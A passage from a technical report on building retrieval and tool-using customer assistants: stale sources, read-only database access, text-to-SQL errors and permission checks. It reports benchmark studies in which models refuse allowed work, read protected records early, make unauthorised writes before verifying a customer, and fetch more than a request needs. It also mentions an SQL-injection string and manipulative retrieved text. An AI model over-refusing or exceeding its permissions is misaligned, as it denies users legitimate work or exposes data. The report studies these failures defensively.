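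The models in that study date from 2024, so a company should test its current model rather than rely on these rates. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a 2026 test that would be easy to copy. Researchers took questions with known answers, changed one detail to give each one a false premise, and added "insufficient information to answer" to the options. The shop could similarly ask about products it has never sold, or remove a page from a test copy of the index and ask about that page's contents.

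### Legal research tools

Legal research can involve all of these failures, because lawyers need the rule in force for a particular court, place and date. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial tools on 202 questions in spring 2024. The tools' makers had promoted retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations, and one had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers to more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research gave them to one in three.

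The researchers compared the faulty answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Many answers had several likely causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Likely cause of a faulty answer | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
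| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Better search would therefore probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which often found useful sources and then misread them.

The questions were designed to be difficult, so the error rates don't apply to everyday legal research. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

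Newer results are mixed. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes an October 2025 test in which three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT scored 79% to 81% for accuracy on 210 questions, while lawyers scored 71%. Scores fell by an average of 11 points on questions that covered several states. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not take part. Afane and colleagues tested those companies' tools, but only on surveys of state law, and found much lower accuracy.

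Das and colleagues included GPT-5 in their test, but only three of the 317 main questions depend on a particular time or jurisdiction. A model could therefore score very well and still be poor at noticing that a rule has expired.

### Why a citation to an old page is convincing

A reader can often expose an invented source by trying to open it, but a stale source still opens. If the shop's assistant refuses the refund and links to the old returns page, the customer finds a working page on the shop's own website that confirms the 30 days. The answer would score 100% for both citation recall and citation precision, and an automatic support checker would mark it as supported. A customer who opens the link may end up more confident in the mistake than one who never clicked. In Moffatt's case, by contrast, the linked page contradicted the chatbot, so reading it would have revealed the problem.

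*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same change in legal AI. Earlier systems invented cases, while those with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date, incomplete or lacking authority. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but to catch an overruled one she has to search for later decisions, because the old judgment doesn't show that it was overruled.

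People also skip these checks. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The paper also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote court filings admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Sometimes reading the cited source would have revealed the error. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on vehicle searches, as still valid while citing *People v. Lopez*, which overturned it. Ask Practical Law AI gave an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, even though one of the articles it cited had "After the Overturning of *Roe v. Wade*" in its title.

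More worryingly, Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer, and left out any case that Westlaw's database marked as overruled. If so, the software kept the false statement but removed the citation, which was the reader's best clue that something was wrong. A validity filter should screen the passages before the model receives them, rather than the citations afterwards.

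*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each legal claim by whether its source supports it for the relevant date and jurisdiction, not just by whether the source is real. A shop can apply a simple version of this by having its software check whether each cited document has been replaced before the assistant sends its answer. This adds one quick lookup per source, provided that whoever publishes a new policy records which one it replaces. The link can then show the dates as well as the title, so a customer who opens an old page sees "Replaced on 1 November 2026" above the 30-day rule.

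## Reading live records with read-only queries

Besides the 45-day rule, the answer to the refund request depends on when the customer bought the boots and whether the shop has already paid him back. The assistant can fetch both facts with a read-only query to the order database, the shop's system of record.

A database query can find the row numbered exactly 10482, report that no such row exists, or count all 3,000 orders waiting for dispatch. The shop could instead export every order as a line of text and add it to the search index, but a nightly copy would often be out of date. An embedding search for order 10482 may also return order 10428, a real order with a believable status, and a search that returns the best five passages can't count 3,000 orders.

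The same goes for account balances and stock levels. A customer's balance may have changed since an email last Tuesday gave it as $240. Text search is still better for finding things people wrote in their own words, such as complaints.

### Fixed tools

The simpler design gives the model a short list of tools, each of which runs a query that a developer wrote in advance. For a tool called get_order, the query might look like this in SQL, the standard language for databases:

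```
SELECT status, purchased_at, refunded_amount
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = :order_id AND customer_id = :customer_id
```

It asks for three columns from the row that matches both numbers. The names with colons are parameters, or blanks for the software to fill in. A lookup then runs as follows:

1. The customer asks, "Can I still return the boots from order 10482?"
2. The model writes the call get_order(10482).
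3. The software checks that 10482 could be an order number and adds the customer's ID from the login, which the model can't change.
4. The database returns one row or none.
5. The model writes its answer from that result.

Parameters also protect against a common attack. If the software pasted the customer's text into the query, someone who typed "10482 OR 1=1" could see another customer's order. When the same text is passed as a parameter, the database treats all of it as an order number and finds no match.

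Fixed tools are most limited when a question needs a tool that nobody has written. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work? (2026)* points out that an organisation pays for each precomputed measure separately, and that these measures cover only what somebody anticipated. If a customer asks which of her orders arrived late and no tool reports delivery dates, the model should say it can't tell, but it might call the most similar tool and guess instead.

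The model can also misread a correct value from a tool. In some databases, "complete" means that the payment has cleared, not that the parcel has arrived, so the tool's description should explain each field. Returning the product's name helps too, because the assistant can then mention "the brown boots you bought on 17 October" and the customer will notice if the order is wrong.

### Letting the model write the query

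In text-to-SQL, the model writes the query itself:

1. The software gives the model the schema, a list of the tables and columns in the database, usually with short descriptions.
2. The model turns the question into SQL.
3. The software sends the query to the database through a restricted account.
4. The database returns rows or an error message, and the model can use an error to correct the query and try again.
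5. The model explains the result.

This design can answer questions that no developer thought of, such as which boots members return most often within a week. If the model invents a column name, the database harmlessly rejects the query. A query that runs but is wrong is more dangerous. For example, if the database spells a status "cancelled" and the model searches for "canceled", the query returns a count of zero and the assistant reports that nobody cancelled an order.

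| | Fixed tools | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| What it can answer | Questions that a developer anticipated | Any question that the data can answer |
| Who checks the query | A developer, once, before release | Often nobody |
| Typical failure | No suitable tool, or the wrong value in a call | A query that runs but computes the wrong thing |
| Best suited to | Customers with common requests | Analysts with one-off questions |

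Many companies will want both fixed tools and text-to-SQL. A shop's customer assistant rarely needs more than fixed tools, because most customers ask about the same few things. Text-to-SQL makes more sense for employees who know the business well enough to question a number that looks wrong.

### Enforcing read-only access

A developer can write "never change any data" in the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. The database can enforce the rule whatever the model writes. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can set up a separate account, or role, with two commands:

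```
CREATE ROLE assistant_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, refunds TO assistant_reader;
```

SELECT is the right to read. If the model writes a command to delete orders, the database rejects it because the role has no right to delete anything.

A SELECT query can still change data by calling a function stored in the database, because some functions run with the rights of whoever created them. The administrator should therefore remove the role's access to such functions. The shop can also send the assistant's queries to a read replica, a second copy of the database that takes its changes from the main one and accepts no others. A slow query on the replica also won't hold up customers at the checkout.

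Time and row limits protect against queries that are far too large, even when no harm is intended. A row limit alone isn't enough, since a query can add up 100 million orders and return a single row. A time limit of, for example, five seconds would stop that query. PostgreSQL lets a session change its own time limit, so the software that sends the query should also keep a timer.

Row limits can themselves cause wrong answers. If the software passes on only the first 1,000 of 3,000 orders and the model adds them up, the total will be much too low. The software should label any result it cuts short before passing it to the model, and the database should do the adding.

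None of this decides which customers' rows a user may see, which is a matter for permission checks.

### Why a read-only label is not enough

Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers tools to a client, the application that runs the assistant. A server can label a tool readOnlyHint to declare that the tool changes nothing. Clients may use this label to skip a confirmation prompt (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can change data, perhaps destructively.

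But the label is only a statement by whoever runs the server, and a dishonest operator can put it on a tool that deletes files. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. It also requires servers to validate every input, control access and limit how often clients call their tools. The Agentic AI Foundation confirms that this version, dated 28 July 2026, is final.

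Even a trusted server can mislabel a tool by mistake. A developer might label a get_messages tool read-only and forget that it marks each message as read. The label is even less informative for a tool that accepts any SQL, like the execute_sql example in the specification, because the tool's effect depends on the query. A read-only label on that tool is accurate only if the database account behind it can't write. The label is useful for deciding when to ask the user for confirmation, but the account's permissions have to prevent writes.

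### Replica lag

A replica receives changes slightly after the main database. The delay is often under a second, but it can grow to minutes when the system is busy. Suppose an employee refunds the boots by telephone at 14:03, and the customer asks the assistant about the refund at 14:05. If the replica is five minutes behind, the assistant will tell him that the shop hasn't refunded him.

If an order's status changes every 12 hours on average, a copy that lags by five minutes will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time, according to the formula for stale copies. The real figure is probably higher, because people tend to ask about an order just after something has happened to it.

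Each result should therefore carry a timestamp showing the time up to which the data is current (14:00 in this case), not the time of the query. The assistant can then say, "As of 14:00, we had not refunded this order", and the customer can see why his refund is missing. The software can also send quick lookups of single orders to the main database and keep the replica for large reports. In any case, the software has to read the main database again before the assistant pays a refund, because the record may have changed.

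### A valid query that answers a different question

A query can compute something other than what the user meant, even when the assistant has full access to up-to-date data. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) call such failures deceptive because the result is often plausible enough for the user to act on.

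Suppose a manager asks on 5 December, "What were our sales last month?" The shop's records contain the following:

- Customers placed orders worth $120,000 in November.
- The shop paid $15,000 in refunds in November, $9,000 of it on November orders and $6,000 on October orders.
- Since 1 December it has paid another $3,000 in refunds on November orders.

Here are five queries that the model might write:

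| What the query computes | Result |
|---|---|
| November orders, before refunds | $120,000 |
| November orders minus all refunds paid in November | $105,000 |
| November orders minus refunds on those orders so far | $108,000 |
| Orders from 1 November until the first moment of 30 November | $109,000 |
| November orders joined to the refunds table | $124,000 |

The first three are reasonable meanings of "sales", and the third will keep falling as customers return more goods. The last two are mistakes. In the fourth query, the database treats "30 November" as midnight at the start of that day and leaves out $11,000 of that day's orders. The fifth combines two tables in a way that produces one row per refund, so orders with two partial refunds, worth $4,000 in total, count twice.

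Experts make these mistakes too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports four examples of the lost last day and four of inflated row counts in the reference answers of a well-known test.

Wrong filters, like the one that loses 30 November, seem to be especially common. Of 288 wrong queries that *Certified Against Which Oracle? (2026)* sorted by type, 129 had a wrong filter, 44 a wrong join and 31 a wrong calculation such as a sum or average. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL? (2026)* found that models often identify the right tables and columns but fail on ratios, conditions, rankings or nested steps. The number of tables in the query made little difference to accuracy, which was 48% with no joins and 45% with three or more.

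The easiest precaution is for the assistant to state its definition, as in "November sales before refunds were $120,000." A manager who wanted the figure after refunds will notice. This won't expose the missing last day, though, because the model will describe the total as covering all of November even though the query didn't.

Alrashed and colleagues tested two checks that could catch it. In one, a fresh copy of a model translates the SQL back into English without seeing the original conversation, and a model then compares the translation with the question. In the other, software creates a small practice database and compares the query's result with the answer a model works out from the question. Together their methods flagged 64% of a leading system's errors. The assistant can decline to answer when a check fails, but about a third of wrong queries would still go undetected.

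### Text-to-SQL benchmarks

The best-known realistic tests are BIRD and Spider 2.0. BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes 12,751 pairs of questions and queries on 95 databases and reports a human score of 92.96%. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on BIRD's public leaderboard was 82% in August 2026, and puts the best general-purpose models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at around 85%.

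Their own model, ReViSQL-K2.6, exceeded the human figure. They trained it by reinforcement learning on examples that SQL experts had checked, so post-training can improve query writing. For each question, the model writes 16 queries and software picks one from the largest group that returns the same result, at a total cost of $0.56. However, the score comes from a corrected set of BIRD questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the leaderboard or the human figure.

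Spider 2.0 uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. The leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page lists a top score of 90.31% on the 547-question Spider 2.0-Snow version, compared with 23.58% for OpenAI's o1-preview with a basic agent. Doing well on BIRD doesn't guarantee doing well on Spider 2.0-Snow. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *ReViSQL* that an earlier version of their model scored 93.2% on corrected BIRD questions but only 55.6% on Spider 2.0-Snow.

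All these scores depend on reference answers that are often wrong. Jin and Zhu found faults in 52.8% of 498 BIRD examples and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries. Some questions were ambiguous, and others relied on false background facts, such as a definition of "K-12" that left out kindergarten. After the researchers checked 100 BIRD examples and corrected 48, one system's score on the 100 rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to a tie for first.

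Spider 2.0's maintainers updated its reference queries in October 2025, after that audit, so the benchmark's current error rate may be lower. Faulty references can lower scores, because correct queries are marked wrong, or raise them, because a system gets credit for making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer. A company choosing a system will learn more from testing it on a few hundred of the company's own questions, with carefully checked answers, than from these scores.

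### Definitions, vetted queries and PayPal

Even a better model can't infer from column names alone whether a shop subtracts refunds from its sales. A semantic layer supplies this information through definitions that connect business terms to the database. For example, it might define "sales" as the value of orders minus refunds on those orders.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about a retail database. The models answered 45.5 to 50.5% correctly when they had only the schema. Adding a 4 KB document of definitions raised this to between 67.7 and 68.7%, and made far more difference than the choice of model. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, but they published their code and data.

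Almost a third of the answers were still wrong, and a model can misapply a definition it has been given. Software can apply the definitions instead. The model picks terms such as "sales" and "November" from an approved list, and ordinary code turns them into SQL. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases (2026)*, each entry has a description for the model and an exact column expression for the code. This is a compromise between fixed tools and free text-to-SQL. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a test by dbt Labs in which systems of this kind, when they failed, usually declined to answer, while free text-to-SQL confidently gave wrong numbers.

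PayPal reports a much larger gain. According to Plumb (2026), in *PayPal says its AI assistant went from 43% to 95% accuracy*, the payments company has an internal assistant that answers business questions for which employees would normally go to its data science team. The assistant already had access to vetted data, but it could, for example, retrieve account records correctly and still apply the wrong definition of "new accounts". PayPal added three things:

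- definitions of business terms
- "golden queries", which specify how to retrieve data for a particular purpose
- playbooks, which set out how to investigate a question, including which customer segments or products to examine

Ren Zhang, PayPal's global head of AI product, said that accuracy then rose from 43% to 95% with the same language model.

This is the company's own figure. The published account doesn't specify the model, the number of test questions, who graded the answers, or how the test treated refusals. It also doesn't specify whether PayPal wrote golden queries for the same questions it tested. If it did, the 95% partly measures how well the assistant finds a prepared answer, and the assistant would probably score lower on new questions.

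*MEM-SQL* (Du, 2026) tested six models on 1,600 requests that could reuse parts of 823 verified queries. Reuse raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 50.0%, a substantial gain but only a quarter of PayPal's. Accuracy was just 29.7% on requests that needed parts of several earlier queries. PayPal's result is plausible for familiar questions because it also added definitions and playbooks, and its questions may have been more repetitive.

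PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a separate shopping assistant to get faster replies. Accuracy improved but was still not good enough, and each new model release created pressure to fine-tune again. Definitions and golden queries, by contrast, can stay the same when the company changes models.

Zhang warned that test questions may not match what people ask in practice. If an assistant gets 95 of 100 test questions right, but the five it gets wrong make up 30% of real use, it will answer only 70% of users' questions correctly. A company can reduce this gap by logging real questions and having an analyst check the queries used to answer the most common ones. Each checked query can then become a fixed tool.

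## Permission checks on what the assistant may read and do

A correct query can still show one customer's order to another. The assistant in the refund example therefore needs a check on whose records it reads, and a stricter check before it pays anything.

### Whose rights the assistant uses

Authentication establishes who is asking, usually through a login, and authorisation determines what that person may see or do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that authenticating a user doesn't establish what they are authorised to do. For example, a customer who has logged in still has no right to read a stranger's order.

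The easiest way to connect an assistant to a company's systems is to give it one account that can open everything any user might ask about. This risks what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it for someone who lacks that authority. Even an honest employee might ask the staff assistant what her colleagues earn, and the assistant's account can open the salary table even though hers can't.

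The assistant is safer when it acts with the user's access rights. When the employee logs in, the login service can issue a token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies her and limits what the assistant may do for her. The salary system then blocks the assistant wherever it would block her. If the assistant uses a single key for everyone, the salary system can't apply her restrictions, because the key doesn't identify who made the request.

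The user's rights are only an upper limit. A manager may have the right to close accounts, but an assistant that summarises complaints for her has no need of it. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires:

authorisation scope = user's rights ∩ assistant's rights ∩ what the task requires

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of sets, which contains only what appears in all of them. If a manager may refund up to $500 and the shop limits its assistant to $100, the assistant can refund up to $100 on her behalf.

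Tokens tend to set these limits broadly. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an "email.send" permission, which covers sending messages but doesn't specify to whom or about what. Software therefore has to check individual calls as well.

### Filtering documents before or after ranking

Suppose a customer service employee asks the staff assistant, "How much can I refund without approval?" The search ranks the shop's documents and passes the best five to the model:

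| Rank | Document | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund limits for managers | Managers |
| 2 | Refund amounts that trigger a fraud review | Fraud team |
| 3 | Minutes of the October meeting on refund limits | Managers |
| 4 | Approval of refunds above $1,000 | Finance |
| 5 | Audit of refunds without approval | Finance |
| 6 | Refund limits for customer service | All staff |

If the software ranks first and filters afterwards, it takes the top five documents, removes all of them and gives the model nothing. The assistant then says it can't find a limit, or guesses one. If the software filters first, the sixth document, which contains the answer, moves to the top.

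Fetching extra documents helps up to a point. If the model needs k passages, the search fetches αk, and the user may not see a share h of those, the filter leaves αk(1 − h). As *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) notes, this is less than k exactly when

h > 1 − 1/α

A search that fetches ten passages to get five will return too few if the employee is barred from reading more than half of them. For an employee who may read only 2% of the collection, the search would need to fetch about 250 passages to get five, even if permissions were unrelated to subject. In practice they are often related, as in the table.

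The timing of a filter can determine whether it works. *CHSR-RRF* (2026) describes a search tool for schools that restricts results to the right part of the curriculum. Without the filter, 76% of results came from outside that part. Filtering before the search gave usable results, but filtering afterward scored zero on every measure of retrieval quality. An exact zero is surprising because about a quarter of the unfiltered results were from the right part of the curriculum, so something else in the set-up may have contributed.

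Filtering first can also improve answers for people with limited access, because forbidden items no longer take up places in the results. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested this on a personal assistant that remembers private and group conversations. Software labelled each memory with the people who were present, and the assistant could later use it only in conversations where everyone present was on the label. With this filter, no forbidden memory reached the model in any of 200,000 contexts across 10,000 simulated histories, whereas an unfiltered search exposed forbidden memories in 82% of its contexts. The filtered search also found more of the relevant permitted memories. Ranking first and then filtering the top 20 did equally well here, but only because those 20 always included enough permitted memories.

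A second check after ranking is still useful, because the index may hold an old copy of the access list. If the software copies permissions every night, an employee who leaves the fraud team at nine in the morning can search its files until the next copy. Checking the five chosen passages against the live list prevents this and takes little computation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using both checks, along with a physically separate index for the most sensitive documents. It calls filtering after retrieval "insufficient alone", since a single fault in that filter would expose everything the search had fetched.

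Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should apply the access list. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system in which language models judge whether a question and its answer suit the user's role. Its best versions were right 75 to 85% of the time, which is far too low for controlling access to salary records. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) doesn't take the request as input, so the request's wording can't affect its decision.

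Databases need finer permission checks than documents do. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks: whether the user may see a particular person or company, a particular area of the business, and a particular field. The first can matter before any query runs. If a shop employee asks about "Maria Lopez" and two customers have that name, the software should remove any customer the employee may not see before the assistant asks which one the employee means. Otherwise the assistant's question would reveal that the other Maria Lopez is a customer.

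### Entitlement and applicability

Whether a user may see a rule (entitlement) is separate from whether the rule covers the case (applicability). Anyone may read the shop's German return policy, but it doesn't apply to a customer in France. That customer is subject to the fraud team's limit on refunds per customer, which he isn't allowed to read. The refund tool can enforce the limit without putting its text in the model's context window.

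Developers can easily confuse filtering by relevance with filtering by permission because the same kind of filter handles both. Suppose a filter gives German customers only documents marked "Germany". This helps the assistant find the right return policy, but if the German office's salary table has the same mark, customers can retrieve that too. The opposite mistake, relying on an access filter to select relevant documents, produces wrong answers. A head-office employee is allowed to read the return policies of all twelve countries where the shop operates, so an access filter alone leaves all twelve in her results, and the assistant may quote the Danish policy for an order from Spain.

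Some requests involve two people. When an employee asks whether a customer can return his boots, the software should use the employee's permissions to decide which documents she may see, and the customer's membership to decide which return rule applies. If it used the employee's account for both, an employee who was a member would tell even non-members that they had 45 days.

A permission check can work as intended and still let the wrong material through. In a prototype described in *Context Kubernetes* (2026), sales agents received human resources policy in most queries because one field was missing, although every permission check passed.

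If the country is missing, the assistant can ask for it, but if the software can't confirm that a user may see a document, it should withhold the document.

### Checking a write at four levels

A write needs more checks than a read because permission to use a tool doesn't cover everything the tool can do. Suppose the model proposes to refund $120 to the customer's card for order 10482. The software can check the call at four levels:

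| Level | What the software checks | Where it finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | May this assistant use the refund tool for customers? | The assistant's settings |
| Action | May it refund to this card, or only to the card that paid? | The shop's rules and the payment record |
| Object | Does order 10482 belong to this customer, and is it within the return window and not yet refunded? | The order and customer databases |
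| Amount | Is $120 no more than he paid, and within the assistant's limit? | The order database and the shop's limits |

If the assistant's limit is $100, this call passes the first three levels and fails the fourth. The software should return the reason with the refusal, so the assistant can offer to pass the request to an employee instead of telling the customer he doesn't qualify.

A limit on each call isn't enough, because a model could pay the $120 as two refunds of $60. The software should count earlier refunds on the order toward the limit, and probably those to the same customer. According to Surapani and colleagues, limiting the combined effect of many calls is one of the main unsolved problems in this field.

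Most of these checks need facts that the tool call doesn't contain. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, sorted the rules in three customer service policies that researchers use to test assistants. The call's inputs alone were enough to check only 14 of the airline's 43 rules, one of the phone company's 50 (a 2 GB limit on extra data) and none of the shop's 28. Some of the shop's rules depended on whether an order had been delivered or whether a gift card's balance covered the price difference. The software has to look these facts up itself, since a model might repeat a customer's unsupported claim to be a member.

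### Can the model judge permission itself?

Writing these checks takes work, so a company might prefer to give a strong model the policy and trust it to decide. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested how well current models do this. They wrote 100 office tasks, each in two versions with different facts in the company's records, so that the request was allowed in one and forbidden in the other. In one task, an employee asks the model to pay an invoice to a new recipient, whom the company has verified in only one version. A model passed only if it completed the allowed version and did no harm in the forbidden one. Opening a confidential record without authorization counted as harm.

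The best of 11 model configurations, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but they failed in nearly opposite ways. GPT-6.2 Astra refused or put off 31.8% of the allowed requests, and the related GPT-6.2 Sol did so for 45.2%. Gemini 4 Neon rarely refused allowed work, and it passed 94.8% of the tasks that didn't restrict reading. It passed only 10.3% of those that did, because it often opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to. For example, it correctly refused to make a forbidden payment, but it had already read the recipient's bank details.

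Across all the models, 78.3% of violations were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by a model that had gathered enough evidence. The models could usually apply a rule once they had found it. In a separate set of 12 tasks that restricted reading, four models had pass rates between 31% and 86% without help. A checklist of about 60 words, which named the conditions to check but not whether they were met, raised the pass rates to between 97% and 100%.

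The 100 tasks are harder than ordinary office work because Zhao and Lin used models' results to help select them. The checklist is encouraging, but whoever writes it must first know which conditions apply to each task. A company that knows the conditions can often have software check them instead.

### Four places to put a rule

A rule such as "verify the customer's identity before changing an account" can go in any of four places:

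| Place | How it works | How to change it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns the rule | Train the model again | The model keeps following an old rule |
| Prompt | The model reads the rule in each conversation | Edit the text | The model overlooks the rule |
| Workflow controller | Code tracks the stage of the conversation and offers tools to match | Edit the code | The code misjudges the stage |
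| Tool | Code checks the condition before it runs a call | Edit the code or its settings | The condition is incomplete or out of date |

Training a model on policies can save space in the context window. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) trains policies into a model's weights and gives each one an identifier, so the prompt can name a policy instead of including its full text. But companies change their policies, so *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) also tests whether models follow a new rule in the prompt when it conflicts with one from training.

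Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, used a simulated bank to compare the other three places. The bank had 698 documents and 97 customer service tasks, which needed an average of 9.5 tool calls each. An unauthorised write was any change the model made before successfully verifying the customer's identity.

They tested five fairly small models with two kinds of retrieval. In one, the model received exactly the documents that the task required. In the other, it had to find them with an embedding search. Each model ran in three designs:

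- a basic agent with the bank's standard instructions
- the same agent with three "skill files", about 4,600 tokens of extra instructions on procedures, conversation and searching
- a state machine, in which code moved the conversation through phases such as verification, planning and execution, and offered only the tools for the current phase

The table shows the share of tasks with at least one unauthorised write.

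| Model | Documents | Basic agent | Skill files | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Supplied | 41.7% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Searched | 12.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Supplied | 10.4% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Searched | 14.6% | 3.1% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Supplied | 4.3% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Searched | 3.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
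| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Supplied | 4.3% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Searched | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supplied | 3.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Searched | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The extra instructions made a statistically significant difference in only three of the ten rows: both rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the second for Qwen3.5-Flash. In these three rows, the basic agent broke the rule most often. Models that already followed the rule did not measurably improve. In one case, the instructions also reduced the share of tasks completed correctly. With its documents supplied, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 25.0% of tasks correctly as a basic agent but only 15.6% with the skill files.

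Across all ten rows, the skill files left task success almost unchanged. They tended to help when the model had to search and to hurt slightly when it already had the right documents. Retrieval mattered far more than any of the designs. The basic agents completed 21% to 53% of tasks when given the right documents and 5% to 21% when they had to search.

The state machine sometimes allowed unauthorised writes, although sending any unverified customer back to the verification phase should have made them impossible. Its code had to infer the current phase, and if it inferred the wrong one, a write proposed by the model could go through. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash and searched documents, the state machine caused unauthorised writes in six tasks where the basic agent had made none. It also significantly lowered task success for four of the five models when they had the right documents.

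Lim and colleagues then moved the same condition to the tools. Whatever the phase, software intercepted any write that came before a successful identity check and told the model to verify the customer first. They tested this with DeepSeek-v4-Pro and supplied documents:

| Design | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
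| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on the write tools | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

None of the 467 writes happened before verification, as expected from a gate that covers every write tool. The more informative result is that task success didn't fall. The researchers tested the gate on only one model, and only with the right documents supplied, so its effect on success could differ under other conditions. The gate also checked only that the customer had been verified. About half the tasks still ended wrongly, because the assistant can still close the wrong account or refund the wrong amount for a verified customer.

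The rates in the larger table also depend on which model plays the customer. When a weaker model played the customer, Qwen3.5-Flash with supplied documents made unauthorised writes in 32.0% of tasks instead of 10.4%. A company should therefore test its assistant on conversations like those it has with its own customers.

### Guiding the assistant through a policy

A refund may depend on a dozen conditions, some of which the assistant has to establish in a particular order. PolicyGuide handles these by turning the written policy into a workflow graph, a map of the required steps and the choices between them. A language model drafts the graph once, and the researchers checked each one against the policy. Then, each time the customer sends a message:

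1. A second model, the verifier, compares the conversation and tool results with the graph.
2. It finds the first step that the assistant hasn't completed and tells the assistant what to do next.
3. It opens a write tool only when the required steps are complete.

The customer's own words establish his choices and consent, but a tool result must confirm any facts about his eligibility. For example, a customer's statement that he is a member doesn't unlock the refund tool until a membership record confirms it.

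Kang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 and simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They measured pass^4, the probability that the assistant correctly completes a task in all four attempts. The middle column shows results for PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a second model checks only the writes.

| | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
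| Shop | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Phone company | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Nearly all the advantage over PolicyGuard came from the phone company, where 27 of the 50 rules required steps in a set order. Many of those steps involve guiding customers through settings on their own phones, so there may be no write operation to check. Only one of the shop's 28 rules required a set order, and the shop's small gain was not statistically significant.

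Tracking progress outside the assistant was essential. When the researchers put the same graph in the assistant's prompt and removed the verifier, the assistant did no better than an unguided one at completing permitted changes. PolicyGuide also made the assistant harder to deceive. Simulated airline customers who lied about their eligibility got a forbidden change in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 20.0% without a guard.

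However, the tested version blocks writes less firmly than the gate used by Lim and colleagues. It intercepts the first unauthorised write, then stops intercepting until the customer's next message, so the call will go through if the model immediately repeats it. The verifier is also a language model and can misjudge a step. A shop could use such a verifier to guide the conversation and still put hard checks on the refund tool. Retrieved documents can also contain text written to manipulate the model, which is another reason to enforce rules outside the model.

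### Doing more than the user asked

An assistant can stay within the user's permissions and still read far more than the request requires. When asked for a bank balance, it might also fetch the customer's recent transactions and card details. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this behavior in seven models. Their 720 test requests covered eight areas, including banking, healthcare and human resources, with six tools in each. For each request, they listed the smallest set of tools that would satisfy its literal wording.

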